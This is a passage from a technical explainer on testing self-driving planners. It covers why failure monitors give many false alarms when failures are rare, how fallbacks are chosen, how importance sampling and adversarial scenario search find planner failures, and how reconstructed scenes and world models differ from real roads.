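The monitor is equally good in every row. If one window in 10,000 precedes a failure, the car fails about once every five and a half hours, and the monitor raises about 18 false alarms an hour. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. A planner good enough for driverless service should fail much less often, so an even smaller share of alarms would be correct.

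A monitor's alarms are right less often when failures are rarer. ROC-AUC doesn't reveal this because it measures how often the monitor scores a dangerous example above a safe one, however rare the dangerous ones are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example from software agents, in which a detector's alarms would be right 25% of the time if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% of the time if 1% failed.

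Tests on deliberately dangerous scenes can make a monitor look much better than it would be on the road. Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor with UniAD in simulated emergencies, where about half of the samples were dangerous. When they set the threshold to catch half of the dangerous samples, 95% of alarms were correct. On ordinary recorded driving, where 8% of samples were dangerous, the figure was 63%. The definition of danger there was broad and included any plan that passed within a metre of another road user.

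They also measured how often the monitor raised false alarms on the recorded driving. Depending on the planner, it caught 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. The recordings lasted only 50 minutes in total, too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

### Choosing a fallback for an unreliable alarm

Whether a car should act on an alarm depends on what the action costs. Let P be the share of alarms that are right, H the harm the fallback prevents after a true alarm, and C the harm it causes after a false one. Acting is worthwhile if

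P × H > (1 − P) × C

When P is 0.9%, there are 111 false alarms for every true one, so the fallback must prevent more than 111 times as much harm in a true alarm as it causes in a false one. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but braking hard in traffic 18 times an hour would not.

False emergency braking already causes harm in vehicles with human drivers. In an investigation it opened in 2023, NHTSA counted 347 reported incidents in Daimler trucks, including 24 with a crash or fire and 13 with injuries. A monitor for a learned planner could create the same hazard if it triggered emergency braking unnecessarily.

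*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off for simulated robot arms. The researchers saved the simulation at many points, then restarted it from each one to compare carrying on with a scripted recovery. In one set of 66 failures, 14 had at least one saved point from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. Allowing the scripted recovery as well raised this to 34. In other conditions, however, the recovery made success less likely. The researchers also calculated that, even with a detector that spotted every failure immediately, stopping and starting again would waste more time than it saved if false alarms interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A car crash does far more harm than a failed robot task, so these percentages don't apply to driving, but the same method can be used there.

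In the simulated emergencies, Xiong and colleagues made the car brake to a standstill at RiskMonitor's first alarm, and UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. A simple rule that checked UniAD's plan against its own predictions of other road users reduced the rate to 33.3%. When a vehicle approached head-on, the collision rate with RiskMonitor was still 55.6%. Every scene was an emergency, so the test could not measure the downsides of braking in normal traffic.

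A gentle fallback is less disruptive, but it slows the car little when the warning is short. Braking at 2 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds takes only 3 metres per second off the car's speed. Developers could instead require more evidence before the car brakes hard. With a small language model as the judge, Yu and colleagues required two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm. The share of alarms that were right rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

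A rule-based checker could provide the second check. Suppose it also catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 1% of other windows, and its errors are unrelated to the monitor's. If one window in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, both would raise 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones per million windows. About 45% of their joint alarms would then be correct, compared with 0.9% of the monitor's alarms alone. The improvement would be smaller if both relied on the planner's perception.

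The car can respond to the weakest alarms by driving on and saving the recording for engineers to examine. Yu and colleagues suggest this use for a very sensitive threshold, which caught at least 88% of mismatches, though fewer than half of its alarms were correct. Engineers would spend some time reviewing false alarms but would also get new examples of how the planner fails.

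## Searching for scenarios that make the planner fail, and training on them

Recordings of weak alarms give engineers new examples of failure only as fast as the planner fails, which is slow even in simulation. If a planner fails in one of every 100,000 runs drawn at random from ordinary traffic, a million runs would produce about ten failures, but chance could easily make it seven or thirteen. The typical error in the estimated failure rate, as a share of the true rate, is 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Reducing it to about 10% takes 100 failures, or ten million runs. At ten seconds each, that is more than three years of simulated driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever the planner changed.

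### Simulating rare situations more often than they occur

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs and xᵢ is the scenario in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the planner fails and 0 otherwise. The scenario has probability p(xᵢ) on the road and q(xᵢ) in the simulation, so its weight is p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

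Suppose 1 in 1,000 cut-ins leaves a gap of less than five metres, and the planner fails in 1% of those and in no others. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. If engineers make half of the simulated cut-ins this tight, tight gaps are 500 times as common as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. They can expect 100 failures in 20,000 runs, which gives an estimated failure rate of 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, or 1 in 100,000. The typical error is about 10%, the same as if they had simulated 500 times as many cut-ins with tight gaps as rare as on the road.

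The estimate can be wrong if the planner also fails in scenarios where the engineers did not look for failures. Suppose it also fails in one of every 100,000 cut-ins with a longer gap, perhaps because of glare. That doubles the true failure rate. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 runs have a longer gap, so there is a 90% chance that none of those 10,000 fails and the estimate stays at half the true rate. If one does fail, its weight of about 2 pushes the estimate to more than five times the true rate.

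To calculate the weights, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs on the road. If tight cut-ins are twice as common as they think, their estimate of failures from cut-ins will be half what it should be. The problem gets worse as scenarios become more detailed. If a scenario has 20 independent features and the simulation makes each twice as likely as it is on the road, the scenario's weight is less than one in a million.

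The same weights can correct a checker's test results. The earlier monitor's alarms were right only 0.9% of the time when one window in 10,000 was dangerous. In a test where half the windows are dangerous, 99% of its alarms would be right. Giving each dangerous window a weight of 0.0002 and each safe one a weight of about 2 brings that figure back to 0.9%.

### Altering a recorded scene until the planner crashes

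Engineers who want examples of failure, and don't need to know how common they are, can use adversarial search. They take a recorded scene and change another road user's path to make the planner fail. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, did this with nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo cars:

1. The program picks a vehicle close to the planner's car and keeps the first second of the recording as it was.
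2. A network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 paths the vehicle could take from there.
3. The program scores each path and puts the one with the highest score into the scene.
4. The planner drives through the altered scene in closed-loop simulation.

The search can save the scenes in which the planner crashes. The score, which comes from an earlier method called CAT, balances danger against plausibility:

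score = P(path | scene) × P(planner's path | path, scene) × P(collision | both paths)

The first term is the probability that a driver would take the path. The other two estimate how the planner would respond and whether the vehicles would then collide. This table uses invented numbers and combines those two terms into one:

| What the other vehicle does | Probability that a driver would do it | Probability of a collision | Score |
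|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Cuts in ten metres ahead | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Swerves straight into the car | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The search would choose the cut-in. Without the first term, it would choose the swerve, which is more likely to cause a crash but is a poor test of how the planner handles real traffic.

The plausibility term is only as good as the model of human driving it uses. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* points out that popular simulators typically control other vehicles with simple rules or by replaying recordings, so they offer little help with building that model.

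SCENGE, described in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to add threats to descriptions of ordinary scenes. For example, the model might add a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry. The researchers gave it traffic regulations, driving-test questions and descriptions of common pre-crash situations. A second program then adjusts the paths of four background vehicles so that they block the self-driving car's view and its escape routes.

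Three planners trained by reinforcement learning collided in 82.0% of these scenarios on average, compared with 75.1% for the best earlier method. Thirty licensed drivers who watched videos of the scenarios rated their plausibility 4.8 out of 5 on average. These ratings suggest the events could happen, but they don't measure how often. The collision rate counts every crash, whether or not a better driver could have avoided it.

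### Removing crashes that nobody could avoid

Searching only for collisions tends to turn up unavoidable ones, such as a car in the next lane swerving into the planner's car with no warning. These scenarios are useless for comparing planners, because every planner fails them. They also make poor training data for reinforcement learning, because every action ends in a crash and gets almost the same penalty. The planner may learn only to drive timidly everywhere.

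Mei and colleagues filtered out unsolvable scenarios with a simple rule-based driver that is given the exact future path of every other vehicle. A scenario counts as solvable if this driver can avoid a collision and complete at least 85% of the route. The researchers then used the driver's results to retrain the network that proposes paths. For each pair of paths, they adjusted the network to favour the one that the driver had handled better. The number of unsolvable scenarios in their test fell from 606 to 20. The remaining scenarios were still dangerous, with an average shortest time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after.

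The filter may accept some scenarios that are unavoidable in practice, because a real driver doesn't know what others are about to do. It also wrongly rejects scenarios in which the car would have to swerve, because the rule-based driver follows its lane and responds to dangers ahead or alongside only by braking.

Unavoidable crashes could distort a failure monitor in another way, because the monitor learns to treat the seconds before each crash as dangerous. If a neighbouring car swerves without warning, most of those seconds look like ordinary driving beside another car. A monitor trained on many such crashes could learn to raise an alarm whenever there is a car in the next lane, and its alarms would still come too late to prevent a crash in the rare case when that car swerves.

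A safety value function needs some unavoidable crashes in its training data, because it has to learn which states lead to a crash whatever the car does. But attacks that no real driver would make harm this kind of checker. If other cars in the training data often swerve into the planner's car, every state with a car nearby gets a low value, and the checker will block normal driving.

### Describing a scenario in temporal logic

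A search needs a precise definition of the event it is looking for. Engineers have usually written a separate scoring formula for each type of event and adjusted its weights by hand. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, published a method in November that avoids those weights. An engineer describes the event in ordinary words, and a language model turns the description into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. One condition for a vehicle braking ahead is

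F[0.8, 2] G[0, 1] (acceleration < −3.5)

F means "at some moment in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval". The vehicle ahead must therefore start braking at more than 3.5 metres per second squared sometime between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene, and keep braking that hard for a full second. A second condition requires that the planner's car would hit that vehicle if the planner did not react.

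The program can also calculate how far a path is from meeting a condition. For example, if the vehicle brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it misses the threshold by 0.5. The program can therefore use the same formula to guide the search and check the result.

The search then runs in this order:

1. A type checker looks for errors in the language model's draft, such as a condition that lets the car react to the braking before it starts. It returns any errors to the language model, which gets up to three attempts to correct them.
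2. The program makes the smallest change to the other vehicle's path that creates the danger, while the planner's car keeps to its original path.
3. It fixes the other vehicle's new path and works out when the danger becomes visible. For braking, this is when the vehicle has slowed at more than 2 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds.
4. It looks for a safe response that starts 0.6 seconds later, to allow for reaction time.

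Each condition can change only one vehicle. Removing this restriction reduced the share of attempts that produced a valid scenario from 71% to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the car safe was to move the threat away. When the program worked out both paths together, the other vehicle kept adjusting to the car's response, and 41% of the planned cut-ins turned into collisions with a car that didn't react.

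The researchers separately checked that the crashes were avoidable. In all 284 valid scenarios from their main comparison, a car could have avoided a collision by keeping its course until the reaction time had passed and then braking gently in its lane, at no more than 2 metres per second squared.

They ran two learned planners on 100 altered scenes from each of two datasets, and on the same scenes before the changes. They also ran a reactive planner on one dataset for reference. A failure was a collision that was the planner's fault or a departure from the drivable area:

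| Dataset | Planner | Failures in original scenes | Failures in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner (learned) | 0% | 6% |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner (learned) | 2% | 17% |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner (learned) | 3% | 13% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner (learned) | 4% | 18% |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 1% | 8% |

The search found weaknesses in all three planners. The results don't show that learned planners are worse than the reactive one, because the reactive planner ran in different simulation software and the margins of error overlap.

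Engineers can also make the scenarios harder by changing one number. When the researchers made the vehicle ahead stop completely and the planner's car have to brake harder, Flow Planner's failure rate in the CommonRoad braking scenes rose from 14% to 57%, and Diffusion Planner's rose from 9% to 28%.

The language model's drafts were less reliable than the search. Across six language models, 152 of 698 attempts produced a valid scenario, compared with 100 of 698 when the models wrote scoring code instead. But in the comparison the researchers had planned in advance, the advantage was too small to rule out chance.

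### Training a planner on the scenarios it failed

Engineers can train a planner on a scenario that makes it fail if they add a safe response for it to copy. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) builds such training examples from recorded scenes in which nothing dangerous happened. Its program chooses a vehicle in the scene and sends it towards a point that the recorded car will reach at the same moment. The program then plans how the car can brake or steer clear, and drops head-on conflicts if it can't find a way round. Because the planners drive from camera images, other software generates new images of the altered scene.

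From 53 recorded scenes, the program produced 188 usable scenarios. The researchers retrained two planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 of them mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They tested the planners' proposed paths on 20 new scenarios in open-loop simulation. They also ran each version 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts the car on a collision course:

| Test | UniAD before | UniAD after | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after |
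|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop: runs with a collision | 66.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| Open loop: distance from the safe path after 3 seconds | 16.8 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.4 m |
| Open loop: plans that overlap an object after 3 seconds | 9.6% | 3.6% | 10.8% | 7.7% |

UniAD copied the safe paths closely after training but crashed almost as often as before. SparseDrive ended up further from the safe paths on average, but it crashed about half as often. A developer who looked only at the distance from the safe path would have wrongly concluded that the training worked better for UniAD.

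SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of basic paths, and the researchers added nine evasive ones taken from the new scenarios. UniAD has no such set, which may explain why SparseDrive improved more, but the researchers didn't test this separately. Adding the paths without retraining raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%.

The figure of 28.2% is probably biased somewhat in SparseDrive's favour. SparseDrive performed best after the second of five training rounds and then got worse, and the researchers reported that version because of its closed-loop results. NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they describe, so they seem to have used the same test to choose the version and to measure it. SparseDrive also drove less like a human in ordinary scenes after the training, where its average distance from the recorded path after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

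The response in the training data can matter as much as the danger. Zeng and colleagues retrained Diffusion Planner on cut-ins and braking vehicles, and varied the safe response that it learned to copy. They tested it on new dangerous scenarios and on the unaltered versions of the same scenes:

| Data added to the original training data | Failures in dangerous scenarios | Change in distance covered in unaltered scenes |
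|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| Original scenes, without the danger | 40.5% | +1.3 points |
| Altered scenes | 34.0% | −1.1 points |
| Altered scenes, with a response that keeps a 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | −3.7 points |
| The same, with harder braking by the vehicle ahead | 24.2% | −4.2 points |

Most of the improvement came from teaching the planner to leave a larger gap. A simpler search method with a similar gap reduced failures further, to 21.7%. The planners that failed least also tended to cover the least distance in ordinary scenes, so part of the gain came from driving more cautiously in general.

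### Matching the scenarios to what the planner can do

As a planner improves, it passes more of the scenarios in its training set and learns less from repeating them. Mei and colleagues therefore predict which scenarios the current planner will fail and train it on those more often. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which training examples are chosen according to the learner's progress.

The program describes the planner at a given moment by recording how it would steer and accelerate in 149 standard situations. A second network combines this "behavioural fingerprint" with the planner's intended actions in a particular scenario and estimates the planner's chance of success there. The program sets the scenario's weight to 1 minus that chance. A scenario with a 20% chance of success gets a weight of 0.8 and appears 16 times as often as one with a 95% chance, which gets a weight of 0.05.

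The planners trained for up to a million steps each. All the methods in the last four rows of this table used the filtered, solvable scenarios:

| Training scenarios | Crashes in normal scenes | Crashes in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Altered scenes, unfiltered | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Solvable scenes, chosen at random | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable scenes, chosen by a fixed measure of difficulty | 14.7% | 35.5% |
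| Solvable scenes, chosen by past results | 14.9% | 35.0% |
| Solvable scenes, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Filtering alone made only a small difference in normal scenes, well within the variation between training runs. Filtering and prediction together brought the crash rate below 16% in 564,000 steps, 41% fewer than the unfiltered method needed. The experiment shows how to train a planner faster, but even the best planner crashed in more than one in ten normal scenes, which is too often for use on the road.

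### Correcting the planner's own mistakes

Altered recordings start from situations a human driver reached, not from the unfamiliar ones a planner's own errors create. DAgger (dataset aggregation), an established method, addresses those unfamiliar situations by letting the planner drive in simulation, using an expert program to determine what the planner should have done in the situations it reached, and adding the expert's actions to the planner's training data.

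*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, August 2026) applied an improved version of this method to SimLingo, a planner that drives from camera images. The researchers first let SimLingo drive until it crashed or broke a rule. The expert then showed how to recover and worked out what SimLingo should have done at each moment in the two seconds before the failure. In separate runs, the expert took over shortly before a predicted crash, waiting until braking alone would no longer prevent it but braking and steering together still could. The researchers left out moments before a crash when the hazard was outside SimLingo's view, because SimLingo could not have learned to react to something it couldn't see.

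Retraining raised the share of routes SimLingo completed successfully from 67% to 73% on Bench2Drive, a set of short routes in CARLA. On much longer routes, its driving score, which combines progress with penalties for violations, rose from 22 to 45. The timing of the expert's intervention appeared to matter more than the amount of data. Takeover rules from an earlier method produced about three times as many examples, but success on Bench2Drive stayed at 67%.

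On Fail2Drive, the benchmark that AutoAgent0's developers used, the planner's success rate on routes with unusual hazards rose from 55% to 63%. The planner braked for animals and drove around a children's slide in the road, although it had never trained on either. But when a wall blocked the road, it succeeded in only 20% of the tests, compared with 100% on the matching routes without the wall. In one example, it seemed to recognise the wall at close range but braked too weakly and hit it. The new training also made the planner too cautious around some roadworks that it should have passed.

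### Failures that a search cannot express

A search can change only what its designers have made into parameters. In each scenario that Zeng and colleagues tested, the program changes the speed and direction of one attacking road user, so it will never put a wall across the road. The search in CriticalScenes is limited to vehicles, and the one that Mei and colleagues used can choose only among paths that its traffic model proposes.

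Zeng and colleagues checked how many of NHTSA's 37 types of pre-crash situation their method could produce. Fourteen types fall outside the method because they involve only one vehicle, an object, an animal or an evasive manoeuvre. The available recordings and maps could represent 16 of the other 23, and the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11. Those 11 types account for 46.9% of crashes, but the method produced only one valid scenario for four of them. The crash shares also come from traffic dominated by human drivers. A learned planner might fail in situations that rarely trouble people, as the planner in Tartu did when it drove round a red light.

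Engineers can add parameters, but the number of combinations to search grows quickly. With ten possible values for each parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion. When a search stops finding new failures, it may have found every failure its parameters can describe, or it may have missed some. This is one reason simulation cannot show that unforeseen situations are covered.

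### The thinner evidence about checkers

These retraining experiments all tested planners. None trained a safety checker on the scenarios a search found, so the claim that such scenarios make better checkers rests mostly on analogy.

Two of the studies include something similar to a checker. Mei and colleagues' network predicts whether a planner will succeed, much as a failure monitor does. Its most confident predictions of failure were right 88.5% of the time, but a simpler method, predicting failure in the scenarios with the lowest estimated value, was right 79.6% of the time. The network also makes its prediction before the run starts, using a record of what an earlier version of the planner encountered in the same scenario, which a car on a new road doesn't have.

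The takeover rule in Zhong and colleagues' system is closer to a checker that works while the car is moving. In runs that ended in a collision, 82% of its first alarms came within the last two seconds before impact, and 65% of the collisions had an alarm in that period. For a common rule that assumes everyone keeps a constant speed and direction, the figures were 51% and 50%. In runs without a collision, the takeover rule raised only a third to a half as many alarms as the common rule. When the expert took over 0.3 seconds later, collisions with the vehicle that had triggered the alarm rose from 11.1% to 28.0%.

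But this rule relies on physics and on exact positions supplied by the simulator, and it wasn't trained on the failures. It also classifies some escapable situations as inescapable. The car hit something in only about 21% of the cases where the rule found no way out.

In earlier experiments with learned checkers, Liang and colleagues trained their monitors on failures from a fixed set of routes, and Oh and colleagues trained their racing checker on deliberately bad driving. Neither study compared its results with those of the same checker trained on scenarios found by adversarial search.

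Results may also differ for checkers. A planner can avoid more crashes by keeping a larger gap everywhere, though the trip takes slightly longer. If a checker becomes more cautious in the same way, it raises more false alarms. The extra false alarms would not show up in NeuroNCAP, because every run contains an emergency.

A direct test would train two copies of the same checker, one on failures from random driving and one on an equal number found by a search. Engineers would count missed dangers and false alarms for both, in emergencies and in many hours of ordinary driving. They would also have to choose which version of the planner to use, because retraining the planner on the same failures could leave the checker out of date.

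## Building simulated worlds, and where they differ from the road

A planner that drives from camera images needs a simulator that can draw new images every time the car moves. Developers can simulate what the car senses with hand-built graphics, reconstructions of recorded scenes, or world models. All three introduce errors, which a planner or checker can learn as if they were facts about driving.

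### Hand-built graphics

Researchers tested AutoAgent0 and SRP in the simulator CARLA. People design its roads, buildings and vehicles, and a game engine draws what the car's cameras would see. The engine can also calculate lidar readings, and it stores the exact position of every object, so it can reliably detect a collision.

Engineers can control everything in such a scene, but somebody has to build it first. To simulate a mattress falling off a van, they need a model of the mattress and of how it bends and slides. The images also look artificial, so a network that recognises CARLA's pedestrians may miss real ones. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of Roach, a planner that performs strongly in CARLA but transfers poorly because the images, physics and traffic behaviour differ outside it.

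### Reconstructing a recorded drive

A reconstruction program starts with the camera images and lidar readings from a real drive, along with the position of each vehicle. In Gaussian splatting, a common method, the program fills the scene with small, soft blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. It adjusts them until the view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded image. It can then draw the scene from positions the car never occupied, and it can move the vehicles because it stores them separately from the background.

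The recording limits what the program can draw. If the real car drove past a parked van, its cameras may never have recorded the far side. When the simulated car takes a different path, the new view may contain blur, holes or floating fragments.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured the damage by running two planners' own object detectors on real and reconstructed images of 17 scenes. The detection score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. HUGSIM is an earlier simulator of the same kind:

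| Images | Detection score, UniAD | Detection score, VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera images | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| AETHER, on the recorded route | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| AETHER, 3 metres off the route | 0.242 | 0.149 |
| HUGSIM, on the recorded route | 0.241 | 0.111 |
| HUGSIM, 3 metres off the route | 0.197 | 0.068 |

Even on the recorded route, AETHER's images lowered UniAD's detection score by 30%. Moving 3 metres to the side reduced it by about another 9%. In HUGSIM, the same move lowered VAD's score by 39%.

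AETHER includes a second network that repairs damaged images. The planner VAD completed 42% of its route on average with the repairs switched on, but 10% with them off. A developer who saw only the lower figure could easily blame the planner for a fault in the simulator.

The researchers therefore mark a moment of a simulated drive as trusted only if the car's heading is within 10 degrees of the recording and the car is close enough to the recorded route for the planner's detector to work nearly as well as it does on the route. The distance limit was 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD. In tests with four planners, 78% of moments were trusted, as were 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault. In the other 36% of those collisions, the simulated images may have contributed to the crash.

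A trusted moment in simulation can still be misleading. When UniAD started 3 metres off the route instead of on it, its driving score fell from 0.52 to 0.25, although its detector worked almost as well. Other parts of its perception may have worked less well, or driving may be harder from that starting position.

### Generating the scene with a world model

A world model can generate video of places that no car has recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that NVIDIA trained on 21,000 hours of driving. The model starts from a single image and a text description of the weather and lighting. After each action by the planner, a conventional simulator moves the car and draws a simple diagram with lane lines, signs and boxes for vehicles. OmniDreams turns the diagram into realistic video, using its recent frames to keep the scene consistent.

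The quality falls as the video gets longer because each new frame builds on earlier ones and their errors. The researchers measured this with Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real video, with lower scores being better. In 20-second runs, FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Before they trained the model specifically for long videos, FVD reached 409.2.

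OmniDreams produces more realistic video than reconstruction when the car leaves the recorded route. The researchers replayed the same drives in OmniDreams and in NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software, and compared their Fréchet video distance (FVD), where lower is better. The two had similar FVD near the route, but NuRec's rose sharply with distance while OmniDreams' stayed much more stable. However, FVD measures whether video looks like real driving, so a world model can score well even if it shows a plausible hedge where the real street has a junction.

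The video and the simulator's diagram also don't always match. When the researchers edited an unusual object into the first image, the diagram had no box for it, and the object often moved strangely or looked distorted. They reduced the problem by training a version of the model with some boxes missing. But if the simulator checks for collisions using its own record of the scene, it could presumably miss a crash with an animal that appears only in the video.

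World models also need far more computing power. OmniDreams can generate video for one camera in real time on one NVIDIA GB300 processor, but the fastest four-camera version used 16.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Most driving simulators learn only from driving recordings, so their developers have little data on events that no car has encountered. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well, in the same form as its cars' sensors.

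Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving action.** They can change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could have safely continued in a situation where it gave way.
- **Scene layout.** They can change the roads, the traffic signals and what other road users do.
- **Text.** They can ask for a different time of day or different weather, or describe an entirely new scene.

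The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include drives in Norway and Death Valley. The company says this gives the highest degree of realism because the simulation starts from real footage. But a dashcam does not measure distance and usually faces only forward, so the model has to estimate the lidar data and fill in what the camera didn't record.

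Waymo's other examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo's cars have also encountered flooding on real roads. The examples show that the model can produce these scenes, but not how often it fails or whether its lidar readings for the elephant are accurate.

The announcement contains no measurements of the model's accuracy. Other developers have published some for comparable systems:

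| Waymo's claim | Waymo's evidence | Measurements of other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic scenes away from the recorded route | Videos | Video quality at different distances from the route (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*) |
| Realistic lidar data | Interactive 3D views | Errors compared with real lidar (Li and colleagues) |
| Realistic longer scenes | Videos | Video quality over 20 seconds (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*) |
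| Better preparation for rare events | None | None in these two papers |

The last claim matters most for safety. To support it, Waymo could compare two versions of the planner, one trained in these scenes and one not, on real emergencies that were in neither version's training data.

### AlpaSim and Halos

NVIDIA has released more of its simulator, AlpaSim, which is open-source and runs the planner, the image renderer, the traffic, the vehicle controls and the physics as separate programs. Researchers can replace one and keep the rest, which helps them trace a change in the results to its cause. NVIDIA supplied about five hours of reconstructed scenes, in roughly 900 clips of 20 seconds each. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced a wider release of NuRec, which lets developers use many more scenes.

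NuRec draws the images by default. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim uses a map and a separate model of the ground to check whether the car has hit something or left the road. This prevents blurred images from causing scoring errors, though they can still cause planning errors.

Outsiders can use AlpaSim to get results unfavorable to NVIDIA. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a planner with 68 million parameters scored higher in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have about ten billion each. The smaller planner's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim scenes, which may have helped.

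Halos, NVIDIA's safety system, includes a method for deciding when a simulated result counts as evidence. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, recommends choosing a simulator to suit each safety claim. Engineers can show that a car rarely brakes unnecessarily by replaying recorded sensor data in open-loop simulation and counting the false alarms. They need closed-loop simulation, realistic sensor data and other drivers who react to show that the car can turn safely across oncoming traffic.

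Engineers then check the simulator against the road by recreating a real drive in simulation, running the same software on it, and measuring where the results differ. They repeat this check as the software and simulator change, and take the differences into account in the safety argument.

The framework also requires enough driving to support each claim. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 20,000 hours, engineers need about 60,000 hours of driving without one. If the true rate were one in 20,000 hours, the chance of no failures in 60,000 hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

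The framework gives example targets rather than results, so outsiders can judge the method but not how well NVIDIA's simulators meet such targets. The testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's safety planning and testing strategy, not the outcome.

### Four parts of the sim-to-real gap

A simulator can be too easy and hide failures, or too harsh and produce failures that would not happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and the road. Only 61 reported more than one broad type of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. A simulator can do well on one type and badly on another, so it helps to consider each separately.

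The difference between UniAD's detection scores on real and reconstructed images is one measure of the gap between simulated and real sensor data. Rain on a lens, glare and weak lidar reflections can widen that gap.

**Vehicle physics.** *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that simulators simplify effects such as momentum and friction. In the earlier lorry example, the car travelling at 20 metres per second had a safety value of −3.33 metres because it could brake at only 6 metres per second squared. If the simulated car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, its safety value would be 5 metres. A checker trained in that simulator would classify the state as safe even though the real car could not avoid a crash.

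**Other road users.** Li and colleagues ran four planners in 55 scenes, first with traffic that replayed the recording and then with vehicles that could brake for the self-driving car. In 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a replayed vehicle drove into the car after it had left its recorded path. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers have not tested whether their reacting vehicles behave like real drivers.

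This affects current benchmarks. In the AlpaSim competition track that *Lao Siji* (2026) reports on, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. NVIDIA reported that a planner derived from OmniDreams collided in 4.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. Fewer rear collisions accounted for 2.3 points of the 2.7-percentage-point improvement, so the size of the gain may depend on how the vehicles behind behave.

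Simulated drivers can also be too careful. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had to add human error to its simulated traffic to produce dangerous events. It gave each simulated driver a chance of ignoring nearby vehicles, lights or signs for a while.

A simulator needs a rule for judging whether the car responded correctly. In NVIDIA's test of OmniDreams, a collision counted only if the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path. This avoids blaming the planner for the simulator's poor images far from that path, but a wide swerve that ends in a crash may not count. The rule is even harder to write for a tornado or an elephant. Stopping might be right for the elephant but not the tornado, and there are few or no recordings of good drivers to compare with.

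In AETHER, traffic affected whether a run ended in a collision more than image quality did. Replacing the original traffic with a few simple vehicles changed the outcome, from a collision to no collision or the reverse, in about half of the runs. Switching off the image repairs changed the outcome in 10% to 15% of runs, and repeating the same test changed it in 5% to 6%. The simpler traffic also had fewer vehicles, so the experiment doesn't show how much the vehicles' behaviour mattered.

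The largest gap between simulation and the road may not be the most useful one to work on. *Sim2Signal* (2026) tested traffic-light controllers with errors in what they sensed, how their actions took effect, how traffic moved, or how the simulator scored them. Each kind of error made the controllers perform worse, but the size of the loss did not predict how well the 18 methods tested could correct it.

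### How a checker can learn the simulator's quirks

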